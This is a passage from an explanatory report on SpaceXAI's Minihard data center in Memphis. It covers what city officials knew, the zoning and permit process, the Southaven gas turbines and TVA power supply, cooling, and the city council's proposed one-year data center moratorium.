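On August 13, 15 days after Musk's post, Young wrote in an opinion column, *Data center investment requires new rules for growth* (Young, 2026), that the communities that succeed will support major investment "while maintaining the trust of the people who call them home". He had more direct contact with the company than the council did. According to The Daily Memphian's *SpaceX recommits to building water recycling plant* (2026), SpaceXAI representatives met him and Doug McGowen, the president of MLGW, in the week of June 23. Minihard already had half a roof by then. The meeting was about the unfinished water plant, and it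 is unclear whether anyone mentioned the new building.

Brett Ragsdale, director of the Memphis and Shelby County Division of Planning and Development, spoke about data center zoning at a council committee meeting on July 7. His division had received Minihard's permit application about four months earlier, and Musk named the building three weeks after the meeting. The Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, reported on the meeting without mentioning Minihard. It quoted Ragsdale on how new rules might treat the smaller data centers that support hospitals. It also quoted Antonio Adams, the city's chief operating officer, who did not want the city to signal "that data centers are bad". Minihard may have come up at the meeting without making it into the article. If it did not, the discussion covered rules for future data centers but not the one the company was already building a few miles away.

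On August 18 the Chamber urged the council to vote against the pause, saying it would weaken the city's competitive position. The parts of its statement that the Memphis Flyer quoted do not include when the Chamber learned of Minihard. ProPublica, in an earlier investigation with the Memphis newsroom MLK50, found that the Chamber had a five-member team to support "the company's rapid expansion plans". The Chamber could plausibly have known about Minihard in advance, but the team's existence is not evidence that the company told it about this building.

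SpaceXAI did not respond to Scientific American's repeated requests for comment. Musk's reply on X is the company's only known statement about the building from that summer, and he did not say which officials, if any, the company had told.

### What industrial zoning allows

Zoning divides a city into districts and sets the uses and sizes of buildings allowed in each. Hardiman reports in *Memphis City Council to consider data center moratorium* that all of Musk's existing local data centers are in industrial districts. He wrote this in August, after reporting that the company had built Minihard, so the statement very probably includes Minihard. It is uncertain which type of industrial district Minihard is in.

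There were three types in the development code that Memphis and Shelby County (2010) adopted jointly:

- Employment districts are for offices, light manufacturing, research and warehouses. Businesses there should be relatively clean and quiet.
- Warehouse and Distribution districts are for storage and shipping businesses, which may operate around the clock and bring heavy traffic.
- Heavy Industrial districts are for businesses that create some nuisance and do not belong near homes.

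A large AI data center, with its rows of cooling fans, fits the code's description of a Heavy Industrial district better than its description of an Employment district. But these descriptions are general statements of purpose. A separate table lists which uses an owner may start without special permission and which need "special use approval", a process that includes a public hearing.

In July 2026 the city still had no zoning rules written for data centers, which the city considered a "novelty use", according to the Tri-State Defender. Smiley complained in August that the city did not regulate matters such as their distance from schools and neighborhoods, noise and community investment. A data center still had to meet the ordinary rules for its district, such as those on height and distance from the property line.

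The company had already benefited from this arrangement at Colossus 1. ProPublica reported that residents could not use zoning to fight that project because the old factory site was already zoned for industry. The company also did not seek tax incentives, which public bodies would have had to review. For these reasons, no elected official had to approve the project.

### Who reviews a building permit

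The city and county run a joint Office of Construction Code Enforcement, which issues building permits for Memphis. Building Club's *Memphis Building Permits*, an unofficial guide to the process, describes these steps:

1. The applicant confirms that the parcel's zoning allows the building and prepares construction plans. For larger projects, an architect or engineer licensed in Tennessee must stamp the drawings.
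2. The applicant files the plans through Develop901, the planning division's online portal.
3. Staff check the plans against the building, structural, electrical, mechanical, plumbing, fire and zoning rules.
4. The applicant corrects any problems, pays the fees and receives the permit.
5. Inspectors visit at each required stage of construction.
6. After a final inspection, the owner gets a certificate of occupancy if the building needs one.

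The council has no part in any of these steps. An applicant who is refused can appeal to a joint city-county board.

The guide says that a major commercial project can take months to review. It is unclear when staff issued the Minihard permit, but the satellite image showed a half-finished roof only about 15 weeks after the first reports of the application. Staff must have approved at least the early work quickly, unless the company started without permission, which nobody has alleged.

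Planning staff probably knew the building's purpose well before the council did. They had to check whether its use fitted the zoning, and Building Club lists a conflict over use among the common reasons for refusing a permit or asking for corrections. They would also have reviewed its electrical and mechanical plans. Computers that draw hundreds of megawatts need far larger power and cooling systems than an office or warehouse, so a reviewer could hardly have mistaken the building for either. This is an inference from the normal process, since the reviewers' notes are not public. Even if staff knew, the information may not have reached Ragsdale or the mayor.

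### Which projects go before the council

Some kinds of development do require a council hearing. The table summarizes the relevant rules in an undated version of Memphis and Shelby County's *Unified Development Code*, which may differ from the one in force in 2026. The Land Use Control Board reviews zoning applications, and the Board of Adjustment handles exceptions to the zoning rules.

| Request | First public hearing | Council hearing | Public notice |
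|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the text of the code | Land Use Control Board | Always | Newspaper |
| Change to a property's zoning | Land Use Control Board | Always | Signs, mail and newspaper |
| Special use or new planned development | Land Use Control Board | Only on appeal | Signs and mail; newspaper on request |
| Variance from a zoning rule | Board of Adjustment | None listed | Mail |
| Administrative site plan | Board of Adjustment, only on appeal | None listed | Mail, only on appeal |
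| Building permit | None listed | None listed | None listed |

If the Tulane Road parcel had been in a residential district, SpaceXAI would probably have needed a zoning change. It would have had to put up signs at the site, and every property owner within 500 feet would have received a letter. If that area had fewer than 25 owners, the radius would have grown in steps to as much as 1,500 feet. Nearby registered neighborhood associations would also have received notice. The council would have held its own hearing after the Land Use Control Board's, and the planning director would have had to advertise the council's hearing in a newspaper 10 to 30 days in advance.

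A building that broke one of the district's limits, such as the height limit, would have needed a variance. That would have required letters to the neighbors and a public hearing before the Board of Adjustment, not the council. There is no sign that SpaceXAI asked for a variance, a special use or a zoning change for Minihard.

These rules did not require staff to tell the council about the permit. Building permits are not on the list of requests that require a hearing or notice. Another provision requires staff to send the applicant a copy of a decision within seven days and keep one at the planning office for public inspection, but not to send one to council members. The extract covers only part of the code, so a city ordinance or internal policy could have required notice, though none of the officials quoted in the dispute has cited one.

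The council's limited role was deliberate. *Memphis Unified Development Code*, a short description of the 2010 code, says the code replaced "a corrupt, politicized process" with one in which politicians set policy by adopting a map of zoning districts. The council decides in advance what owners may build in each district, and owners who follow the rules do not need to win over politicians for each project. The drawback is that the council can be slow to respond to new kinds of buildings. A data center of several hundred megawatts was hardly imaginable in 2010, but until the council changed the code, its earlier decision about industrial land still applied.

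### Earlier disputes over information

Council members had complained since the company arrived about being left out. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton learned about Colossus 1 from the evening news on June 5, 2024, according to Michigan Public (2024). According to ProPublica, the Chamber held that a private business had no obligation to seek the community's views.

The company first appeared before the council in early 2025, almost a year after coming to Memphis, according to The Daily Memphian's *Proposed xAI water plant is the ‘right thing to do’*. It needed a vote that time because it wanted to buy 13 acres of city-owned land for a water plant costing about $80 million. The plant would clean treated sewage for industrial cooling, so that the company's data center and other large users would take less water from the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. Several members said they did not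 trust Musk or the company, and the council postponed its decision. The commentator Otis Sanford, on the local radio station WKNO FM (2025), gave the company's earlier lack of transparency as the first reason for the council's reservations.

Cooper-Sutton was the only member to vote against the land sale at a committee meeting that year. When she told a company representative that Musk "does not do good business", Smiley cut off her microphone for getting personal, the Memphis Flyer reported. By 2026, Smiley was making a similar complaint about the company.

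In April 2026 the company suspended work on the water plant. It said on X that it was giving priority to "other more immediate projects at the site", without naming them. Young wrote in a City of Memphis bulletin that he had acted "when we learned the project was being put on pause" and had spoken to the company's leaders, who then publicly repeated their promise to build the plant.

The council questioned city officials about Minihard on June 9. Sells (2026) covered the meeting for the Memphis Flyer in *Tensions Between Council and Mayor's Office Emerge in Committee Hearing on xAI*. Council member Jerri Green asked how far along construction was, and Tannera George Gibson, the city's chief legal officer, said she did not know. Gibson said the land sale had closed in mid-May and that the city could take the land back if the company did not begin substantial construction within a year.

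Smiley remembered hearing that the company would eventually hand the plant over to the city. Gibson answered that the plan had always been for the company to own and run it. Smiley said the council would have taken "a different position" had it known, the Memphis Flyer reported. Seven weeks before Musk named Minihard, Smiley was already accusing others, including the city's own administration, of giving the council unreliable information.

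Scientific American quoted McGowen as saying of the suspension, at a second hearing on June 23, that "we learned at the same time as everyone else". The Memphis Flyer reported that he told the council the company's engineers had left and it needed a new team before it could resume work in early 2027. The company had given him and Young only a verbal commitment, though it had promised a written timetable. Gibson said the city could not force the company to build the plant, and acknowledged under questioning that Memphis was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership".

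Sarah Houston, who runs the environmental group Protect Our Aquifer, asked the council to demand a binding agreement and a public hearing with the company. She told members that Young had turned down her group's earlier request for a public meeting. She estimated that finishing the plant would cost another $100 million, which is less than three days of Anthropic's payments for computing capacity.

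McGowen's remark about the water plant shows that even officials in regular contact with the company could learn of its decisions late, though it does not establish what MLGW knew about Minihard. The company had a much stronger reason to keep officials informed about the plant, which the city had requested and sold land for, than about a building on its own property.

### Nondisclosure agreements

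Before the Macroharder project became public, Southaven alderman William Jerome signed a nondisclosure agreement, the best-documented one involving SpaceXAI and a local official near Memphis. He told Scientific American that it was his first such agreement and that his city had nothing to hide.

The opinion blog Smart City Memphis has accused public agencies of signing such agreements related to the company's Memphis projects. Its post does not name the agencies or describe the terms. There is no public evidence that any Memphis official signed an agreement about Minihard.

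If Memphis officials had signed such an agreement, some of them would have known about the data center and been unable to tell the council, which would change the meaning of Smiley's complaint. Without one, planning staff were free to mention it, and they more likely said nothing because nobody asked or thought it necessary.

### Whether the company hid the project

One account is that SpaceXAI kept the project from the council. The company made no announcement during construction, and Musk confirmed the data center only in reply to another user's drone footage. The company had earlier bought the Southaven warehouse without announcing it and left some Memphis officials to learn about Colossus 1 from the news. By the summer of 2026, council members had also told the company's representatives that they were unhappy about being left out.

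The other account is that the project was on file and nobody had a duty to tell the council. The company applied through the normal public process, and local reporters found the application and linked it to xAI. According to *Shelby County Develop 901 Permitting*, an entry in Govlaunch's directory of local government projects, the planning division's site has a public search tool for pending and completed applications. The Develop901 portal also has a daily permits report. Council members and their staff could have looked up the application, or asked Ragsdale about it on July 7.

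The evidence better supports the second account, although the company withheld the building's purpose from the public. It did not hide the building itself, but a council member who found the application would still have had to ask what the building was for.

There is no evidence that the company lied to the council about Minihard or asked staff to keep quiet. It may have stayed silent to avoid opposition, or because that is its usual practice when it needs nothing from the city. The comparison with Macroharder favors the second explanation. Mississippi officials formally announced that project, which involved state tax exemptions and negotiated local fees. In Memphis, the company went before the council when it wanted city land. For Minihard, it needed neither land nor tax breaks from the council.

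City staff probably knew what the building was for, and if they did, they also bear some responsibility. They apparently had no legal duty to tell the council, but nothing is known to have prevented them, and the council was already considering rules for data centers. Messages between the company, the planning division and the mayor's office would show who knew and when, but none have become public.

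Bobby White, the Chamber's chief government affairs officer, had told ProPublica that changing any company's behavior "comes down to changing the policy that allows for it". The ordinance that Smiley and his colleagues introduced would change the policy that had let staff give approvals on their own. It would stop staff from issuing building permits or site plans for new data centers, according to Hardiman in *Council committee passes data center pause*.

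## How the fourth building is to be powered and cooled

Minihard's 220,000 chips need about 440 MW, more than all the computers in Colossus 1 need. Musk expected the chips to start running around the beginning of October 2026. At that time, the only known power source large enough was a gas turbine plant in Southaven, Mississippi, which sends electricity across the state line to Tulane Road. In late November, SpaceXAI also connected the complex to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) grid. The company has not said which source feeds which building, so any estimate for Minihard has to start from figures for the whole complex.

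### Why the power comes from Mississippi

The local grid could not deliver that much electricity as quickly as the company wanted. Fortune (2025) reported in January that MLGW, the utility, had to schedule construction of a substation, at xAI's expense, to supply just the first 150 MW at Colossus 1. xAI ran temporary generators in the meantime. By May the site was receiving that 150 MW, and MLGW expected to add another 150 MW in the fall if TVA approved (MLGW, 2025).

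Tulane Road looked like a good place to connect a large customer because TVA's gas plant was nearby and a very large substation stood just west of the site. But in May 2025 xAI had not made a final request for power there, and MLGW was waiting for one before studying the effect on its system. *XAI's second data center could use enough electricity to power 40% of Memphis* (Hardiman, 2025) reported that the two had discussed as much as 1.1 gigawatts, but that amount was not coming soon and MLGW was not formally studying it.

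The company brought in portable gas turbines instead. Epoch AI saw several in Southaven in a satellite image from September 8, 2025, and by October 19 they looked fully connected. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) let portable turbines run without air permits as long as each one left within 12 months. Epoch AI suggests the company may have put them on the Mississippi side to get faster approval.

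xAI had already used temporary turbines at Colossus 1. In early 2025 it applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines there, and four months later the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, counted 35 turbines from the air. The county health department later approved the 15. An attorney at the center told Scientific American that the temporary machines left Memphis at about the time similar ones began appearing in Mississippi.

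Portable turbines are quick to install but waste fuel. A combined-cycle plant uses heat from its exhaust to generate more electricity, which can make it about 1.5 times as efficient. Daniel Cohan, an environmental engineer at Rice University, told Scientific American that the company was burning "more gas" and releasing more pollution than it needed to.

### The temporary turbines and the July 30 agreement

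In January 2026 xAI said it was running 27 turbines for Colossus 2. MDEQ counted 46 at the Southaven site in May, 60 in June and 69 by July, when the plant's capacity was about 1,775 MW. Mississippi has also given the company permission to build a permanent plant there, with 41 turbines and a combined capacity of about 1,200 MW. At least 27 of the 41 were under construction in July.

The 1,775 MW figure very probably covers only the temporary fleet, because dividing it by 69 gives about 26 MW per turbine, close to the 29 MW average for the permanent ones. If so, the permanent plant would be about a third smaller than the fleet it replaces.

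On July 30, a day after Musk named Minihard, a Mississippi commission acting through MDEQ signed an agreement with MZX Tech, the SpaceX subsidiary that owns the site. The timing probably had little to do with Minihard, since the first turbines were about to reach their 12-month limit. The agreement allowed 13 turbines to keep running through the end of the year because construction of the permanent plant was late. It also set dates for removing the others as permanent turbines come online. In a statement quoted by Larkin, SpaceXAI called this a "fixed removal timeline" for all 69 turbines.

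The capacities in this table are based on the assumption that the temporary turbines are all the same size. The middle row is inferred from the other two.

| Temporary turbines | Approximate capacity | Latest removal |
|---|---|---|
| 13 with extra time | 330 MW | End of 2026 |
| 14 others from 2025 | 360 MW | Probably during 2026 |
| 42 added in 2026 | 1,080 MW | 2027, with the newest allowed through July |

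On this schedule, about 1,080 MW of temporary capacity would remain at the start of 2027. The 27 permanent turbines under construction in July would add about 790 MW if the company finished them by then, which is uncertain because it had already missed one deadline for the permanent plant.

The plant stands between two neighborhoods. An acoustics firm reported in March that its low-frequency noise could be four to 16 times as loud as the usual background in a quiet suburb, depending on distance. The company built a $7 million sound wall, but Scientific American found that it did little to reduce the noise in nearby homes. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in November that Musk was trying to buy hundreds of houses in the area, partly to ease noise complaints and partly to house construction workers.

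### The Clean Air Act suit

The NAACP, the civil rights organization, sued over the temporary turbines in April 2026, according to Scientific American. Larkin dates the suit to February, but may be referring to the notice that the Clean Air Act requires before a suit.

The main legal question is whether dozens of portable turbines running together are a single stationary source of pollution. The NAACP argues that they are and that the company therefore needed a permit before running them. The company relied on MDEQ's view that a portable turbine needs no air permit if it is removed within a year. William Jerome, the Southaven alderman, took the same position, saying the turbines were unpermitted but "not illegal."

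In January the US Environmental Protection Agency said that temporary turbines may still need permits if their emissions exceed federal thresholds. That helps the NAACP, but the agency said only "may", so it is still arguable whether these particular turbines need permits.

In June, the Justice Department asked to join the case and urged the court to dismiss it, arguing that shutting down Colossus 2's power source would threaten AI innovation and national security. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn declaration that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The Pentagon has a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. Mississippi's governor warned in a letter filed with the Justice Department's papers that an order to stop the turbines could disrupt the state's economy.

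These arguments about the harm of a shutdown do not settle whether the turbines needed a permit. They are also weaker now than they were in June. If the new grid connection supplies as much as Musk says, the complex could keep many of its computers running without the temporary turbines.

In May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would apply while the case continued. It estimated that 33 unpermitted turbines could emit 2,508 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. In a revised motion in June, the NAACP estimated the site's emissions at about 26 times those of TVA's Allen gas plant in Memphis.

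Frank Pallone, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, gave higher figures in a July 28 letter to Musk. According to research he cited, the turbines could emit roughly 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, 7,000 tons of carbon monoxide and more than 40 tons of formaldehyde. His nitrogen oxide figure is consistent with the NAACP's rate of 76 tons per turbine, at which all 69 would emit about 5,200 tons a year.

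Both figures are estimates of what the turbines could emit, not measured emissions. One resident's air monitors near the site recorded fine particles above the federal daily standard about a third of the time over four months, but they could not show how much came from the plant. SpaceXAI said in its July statement that it was investing in emission controls for mobile turbines.

The suit was still unresolved in early September 2026. Environmental groups separately challenged the permit for the 41 permanent turbines, but Mississippi has since upheld it, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). More than 300 people had attended the state's public hearing on the permit, and every speaker opposed it.

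### What the grid has agreed to supply

TVA sells most of its electricity through local utilities such as MLGW, but it supplies some large customers directly. In August 2026 SpaceXAI asked to become a direct customer. Hardiman reported in *SpaceXAI asks for more power* that the request was for the Colossus 2 campus on both sides of the state line.

On August 20 the TVA board approved a "Load Greater than 100 megawatts", according to a press release that did not name the customer or the amount (TVA, 2026). The technology news site Techstrong.it identified the customer as SpaceXAI and reported that the company had requested 100 MW for Macrohard and Minihard. This is the clearest public link between Minihard and a specific electricity supply. Even if Minihard got all 100 MW, that would cover less than a quarter of what its chips need.

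The 100 MW may be a minimum, and the board's approval could cover a much larger supply. TVA has special rules for customers that need more than 100 MW, and the wording of the approval matches that threshold.

Musk gave a much larger figure on November 29, writing on X that the company was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA "at half a megavolt", or 500 kilovolts, which would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". Voltgrid News pointed out that TVA had not confirmed the amount and that "connecting" did not mean power was flowing. The next day, The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* described the two as officially linked. Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that TVA welcomed the company on X but did not answer questions about the terms or the expected peak load.

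The connection therefore exists, but Musk is the only source for its size. A gigawatt would equal about a quarter of the 4,120 MW of new capacity that TVA plans to build under its 2027 budget. It is also unclear whether TVA must supply the full amount at all times or can reduce it when demand is high elsewhere.

It is also unclear how much MLGW supplies at Tulane Road. Its talks with the company in 2025 did not amount to an agreement, and the company made its largest known request directly to TVA, bypassing MLGW.

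SpaceXAI has to pay for the transmission lines and other equipment that connect it to TVA. It also pays a new data center rate, which took effect on October 1 and is about 10 percent higher than the old one. Existing customers get a three-year transition. TVA says the connection should not affect rates or power in Memphis. Focal News noted that TVA had not explained in detail how it would divide the costs of serving the campus among its customers.

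### Whether there is enough power for Minihard

SpaceXAI has not published the Power Usage Effectiveness of Colossus 2. The table uses an assumed ratio of 1.2, meaning the site draws 20 percent more electricity than its computers do. It compares the site's total use with the supply from the permanent gas plant, alone and with two possible amounts of TVA power.

| Computers running | IT power | Total need | Permanent plant only | With 100 MW from TVA | With 1,000 MW from TVA |
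|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex in June 2026, before Minihard | 946 MW | 1,135 MW | 65 MW spare | 165 MW spare | 1,065 MW spare |
| Epoch AI's projection for early 2027 | 1,531 MW | 1,837 MW | 637 MW short | 537 MW short | 363 MW spare |
| Musk's September chip count plus Minihard | 1,650 MW | 1,980 MW | 780 MW short | 680 MW short | 220 MW spare |

The permanent plant could just about run the complex as it was in June, but not with Minihard added. An extra 100 MW would make little difference. To run all three buildings at full load once the temporary turbines are gone, the company will need roughly the amount of grid power that Musk announced.

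Minihard could start before then because the temporary fleet is larger. The fleet's 1,775 MW capacity was about 640 MW more than the complex's estimated need in June, and Minihard would use around 530 MW, including cooling. But by September, Musk was counting 110,000 more chips at Colossus 2 than Epoch AI had assumed for June. With all of those chips and Minihard running, the complex would need more power than the temporary fleet could supply. The company would then need some permanent turbines or grid power, or have to leave some chips idle.

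These comparisons overstate the available power because they assume that every turbine runs at full capacity. Operators keep some turbines in reserve for repairs, and gas turbines produce less in hot weather. In June, MDEQ counted 60 turbines with a combined capacity of perhaps 1,540 MW, and Epoch AI estimated that they could support about 900 MW of IT power. At that ratio, the permanent plant would support about 700 MW of IT power, less than the complex was using before Minihard.

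Batteries can help with short gaps in the power supply. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reported that a July satellite image showed 720 Tesla Megapacks, which are container-sized batteries. In November Knuhtsen and colleagues put the amount being installed at 5.9 gigawatt-hours, which could run the whole complex, including Minihard, for about three hours. Batteries can also smooth the sudden swings in demand that AI training causes, or let the site draw less from the grid at busy times, but they have to recharge, so they can't make up for a permanent shortfall.

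Several figures needed to settle the question are not public, including the complex's actual power use and the number of permanent turbines running. The two further Southaven sites that Musk announced in November would need about another 840 MW for their chips alone, more than the spare capacity in even the most favorable case for all three buildings.

### Pearson's figure of 2 gigawatts

State Representative Justin Pearson wrote in an opinion article supporting the pause that Colossus 1 needs more than 300 MW and that the other three data centers raise the total to 2 GW. Word In Black quoted the passage in August. Epoch AI's estimate of 340 MW of IT power for Colossus 1 supports his figure for that site.

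The total is about right for all four buildings at full load, but it was too high for August, when Minihard was not yet running. The estimates below use the same 20 percent allowance for cooling and other equipment.

| Buildings | IT power | Total power |
|---|---|---|
| First three, June 2026 | 1.29 GW | 1.54 GW |
| All four, using Epoch AI's projection | 1.87 GW | 2.25 GW |
| All four, using Musk's chip counts | 1.99 GW | 2.39 GW |

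SpaceX's own forecast is similar. On its August earnings call, the company said it expected to have more than 2 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of the year, according to a summary by Bavto (2026). That forecast was for the whole company, so it could include sites other than these four.

Pearson also wrote that 2 gigawatts could power a million homes, but at the rate Scientific American used for the Southaven plant, that much power could supply nearly 1.6 million.

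### Cooling and water use

Satellite images show that Colossus 2 is cooled mainly by equipment that does not evaporate water. In September 2025 Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers there, enough to cool about 200 MW. A chiller works like a large air conditioner. It cools the liquid that carries heat out of the building, and fans blow the heat into the outside air.

The company later added long arrays of dry coolers, which are simpler. Warm liquid flows through tubes while fans blow air across them, much as in a car radiator. The first array was almost complete in January 2026. Epoch AI expected Minihard's expansion to have three similar arrays, each a grid of six by 24 coolers.

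Both systems can reuse their liquid. The cooling towers at Colossus 1 instead remove heat by letting some of the water evaporate, so the site has to keep replacing it. Dry cooling saves that water but generally takes more electricity, especially on hot days, when the outside air absorbs less heat.

Minihard's water use is therefore probably low for a building with its power demand. It is unlikely to be zero, because the company has to fill the pipes and replace any water lost. The company could also add evaporative cooling later, as it did at Colossus 1. There appears to be no public figure for water use at Tulane Road, either for Minihard or for the whole complex.

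The best-known complaints about the company's water use concern Colossus 1. Pearson was referring to that building when he claimed that cooling takes "millions of gallons of fresh drinking water", and he did not give a time period. The suspended water-recycling plant was also meant for Colossus 1 and other large users nearby. Neither is good evidence about Minihard, whose planned cooling equipment would strain the power supply more than the aquifer.

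## The proposed one-year pause and what it would have covered

The ordinance that the Memphis City Council took up on August 18, 2026, would have stopped staff from approving new data centers in the city for a year. It would almost certainly not have stopped Minihard, because SpaceXAI already had permission to build and the building was nearly ready for use by the earliest date the ordinance could have become law. The pause would have mattered more for the next project by SpaceXAI or another company.

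### The text of the ordinance

*Memphis Moves Forward on Proposed 12-Month Data Center Moratorium*, a 512 Pixels blog post, quotes the ordinance's title, which covers every step from the "acceptance" of an application to the "issuance" of a permit. The freeze would have applied to building, zoning and land use permits, along with "other associated infrastructure permits". Staff could not have accepted new applications, continued reviewing those on file, or issued permits awaiting a signature. Hardiman, who had a copy of the ordinance, summarized it as a block on building permits and site plans.

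The definition of a data center was broad and set no minimum size. It covered any building or campus "primarily designed for housing, operating, or maintaining computer servers", as well as storage, networking and telecommunications equipment, according to the Memphis Flyer. A hospital with a server room would not have counted, because its main purpose is medical care, but a separate building for its servers probably would have. Brett Ragsdale, the planning director, had brought up these smaller data centers in July.

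The definition also included a data center's cooling systems, backup generators, substations and battery storage. That would have made it hard for a company to get a large project approved in pieces by describing some of them as something other than a data center. In June, Measured AI had mistaken Minihard for part of Macrohard's supporting equipment, but the pause would have covered it either way.

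During the pause, staff would still have had to find out what each building was for. The published details of SpaceXAI's March application did not include the building's function, and an applicant could have been equally vague.

Data centers that were already running could continue to operate. Wittenberg also reported that the ordinance would not apply to the company's existing sites.

The city would have used the year to add rules for data centers to the Unified Development Code, the zoning code it shares with Shelby County (Dries, 2026, *City Council talks data center pause and votes on new MATA board*). The subjects included noise, pollution and buffer zones between data centers and homes. A year is not long for this work, because staff would have had to draft the rules and take them through two public hearings.

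Hardiman reported in *Could Memphis ban data centers?* that the council had begun discussing zoning changes for data centers before Musk named Minihard. Smiley, however, said the fourth building was his reason for proposing a pause.

### Sponsors and the first two votes

Council chair Jana Swearengen-Washington sponsored the ordinance with JB Smiley Jr. and Jerri Green, who was also the Democratic candidate for governor of Tennessee. Word In Black's *Memphis Wants to Hit Pause on Musk's Data Center Boom* (2026) and the Memphis Flyer's report on the August 18 meeting both list these three sponsors. The day before the meeting, the Flyer had listed Yolanda Cooper-Sutton instead of Green. That article is less reliable because it appeared before any of the sponsors had spoken publicly and before the newspaper knew how long the pause would last. Cooper-Sutton may have backed an early draft, or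 the newspaper may have made a mistake.

The ordinance passed a committee on August 18 and went to the full council the same afternoon. All 13 members voted for it on first reading.

Support was weaker than the unanimous vote made it look. Members can vote for an ordinance on first reading to keep it moving without committing to the final version. Janika White had asked in committee whether a moratorium could expose the city to lawsuits and other "potential collateral consequences". Two other members who voted yes, Philip Spinosa and Jeff Warren, presented their own plans for regulating data centers two weeks later.

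The second reading, on September 1, was more contentious. Hardiman (2026) reported in *Fight about data center pause builds at City Hall* that some members had begun to object to the moratorium, while others used procedural maneuvers to try to delay the two alternative plans. The ordinance passed again, but the Memphis Flyer did not report the vote count. The ordinance had to pass one more vote to become law, but in October the council chose a shorter pause instead.

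### Whether it would have stopped Minihard

SpaceXAI had been building Minihard since at least June, and Wittenberg described it as already under construction. Some coverage, however, implied that the pause was aimed at a building the company had yet to start. Word In Black called Minihard a "proposed" data center and reported that Swearengen-Washington said the pause would let the city study its environmental impact. The city could have done such a study, which might have helped in drafting the new rules.

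The council held the first two readings two weeks apart. At that pace, the third would have fallen on September 15. On September 25, Musk said that the next 220,000 chips would start running the following week. Even on the fastest likely schedule, the ordinance would have taken effect when the building was finished or nearly finished and workers were installing computers in it.

This table shows what the pause could have covered at that point. The last column is inferred from the ordinance's title and definition and from the ordinary permit process.

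| Approval or work | Position in mid-September 2026 | Likely effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Building permit for the main structure | Almost certainly issued by June | None |
| Construction | Finished or nearly finished | None |
| Expansion of 131,040 square feet | In the permit records by late June | Probably none |
| Final inspection and certificate of occupancy | Possibly still to come | Probably none |
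| New permits for outdoor cooling, batteries or substations | Unknown | Possible delay |
| Gas turbines in Southaven | Outside Memphis | None |

The building permit is the strongest reason to think the pause would not have stopped Minihard. The ordinance would have frozen new permits, but nothing in its reported terms would have canceled those that staff had already granted. Tennessee's Vested Property Rights Act of 2014 also generally lets the holder of a building permit finish a project under the rules that applied when the local government approved it. If the city had tried to stop the work, SpaceXAI would have had a good argument in court.

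A certificate of occupancy lets an owner start using a finished building. The ordinance's title does not include it, unless "other associated infrastructure permits" is read very broadly. Staff issue it after checking that the builder followed the approved plans, so refusing it under the pause would have amounted to canceling the permit.

The main uncertainty is the equipment outside the building. Minihard needs long arrays of dry coolers, and the complex was also adding batteries and a connection to the TVA grid. The definition expressly included such equipment. If SpaceXAI still needed city permits for some of it in September, staff would have had to decide whether it belonged to a new data center or to one the city had already approved. A strict decision could have limited how many of Minihard's chips the company could run, but it would not have kept the building closed.

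The reported title and definition contain no exemption for industrial districts. Such an exemption would have defeated much of the pause's purpose, since companies are most likely to put large data centers in those districts. Hardiman wrote in the first article on the proposal that Musk's existing local data centers are all in industrial districts and "are unlikely to be affected by an ordinance". Hardiman probably meant that those sites already had the zoning they needed, not that the pause exempted industrial land.

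The same ordinance would have stopped Minihard if the council had passed it before March 2026. Staff could not have accepted the application, and SpaceXAI would have had to wait up to a year or build elsewhere. The ordinance would also have blocked any further data center on the company's land in Memphis.

### The case for a pause

Swearengen-Washington said the city owed residents "a full review of noise, environmental impact, and infrastructure strain". She also wanted companies to agree to community benefits, job training and hiring commitments. Johnson (2026) reported in *Memphis Data Center Moratorium Begins City Hall Process* that she believed a pause would give the council "time and a voice" without turning development away.

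Council members wanted a say in data centers like Minihard. SpaceXAI needed nothing from the council for that project, so members had no chance to ask for hiring commitments or noise limits. Rules requiring a hearing for large data centers would have given them that chance. The one-year pause would have kept companies from getting more projects approved under the old rules while the city wrote the new ones.

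The environmental group Protect Our Aquifer made a similar argument. It called the pause "12 months to write the rules that should have existed for over two years" and acknowledged that the pause would not close existing facilities. The group asked for minimum standards on water sources, air pollution, public notice and community benefits, and for voting seats for residents who live with the effects of data centers. Of these, a notice requirement would most directly address Smiley's complaint.

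On September 1 the group's director, Sarah Houston, told the council that the rules should also cover turbines and bar city officials from signing nondisclosure agreements. She wanted the city and county to act together. A city ordinance alone would leave the rest of Shelby County open to new data centers, and no local law in Tennessee can apply in Southaven, where the turbines for Minihard are.

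This limit weakens the environmental case for a pause in Memphis alone. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that developers sometimes respond to local opposition by moving to a neighboring district with weaker protections. It cites a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it affects people who share the same air and water. The description resembles SpaceXAI's expansion into Southaven, although no public evidence shows that opposition in Memphis caused that move. The institute proposes a national moratorium, which would prevent developers from moving projects elsewhere in the country.

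### The Chamber's argument about leverage

The Greater Memphis Chamber argued that many communities oppose data centers because they lack the power, water, infrastructure or logistics to support them. It believes Memphis has all of these and can therefore bargain from a strong position. In a statement quoted by the Memphis Flyer, the Chamber said a moratorium would give up that leverage just when the city is most competitive. It also said it was committed to making sure new data centers invest in the community.

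The potential loss of revenue supports part of this argument. Cleanview put revenue from AI data centers at $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a year's delay to a building with 440 MW of computers would cost its owner about $4.4 billion to $5.3 billion. A company facing that loss would seriously consider other places, including neighboring Southaven.

But judging by the same figures, a company might offer a lot to avoid a delay. The city could bargain for such an offer only if it had something to withhold, and the council had nothing to withhold from a project on suitable industrial land. The Chamber could still negotiate informally with companies, as the city had over the water recycling plant, but SpaceXAI's suspension of that project shows that this approach is weak.

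The claim about power was also only partly right in August, when SpaceXAI still depended on turbines in Mississippi. It became more accurate with the connection to TVA in late November.

### Lomax's objection and the neighborhood tax fund

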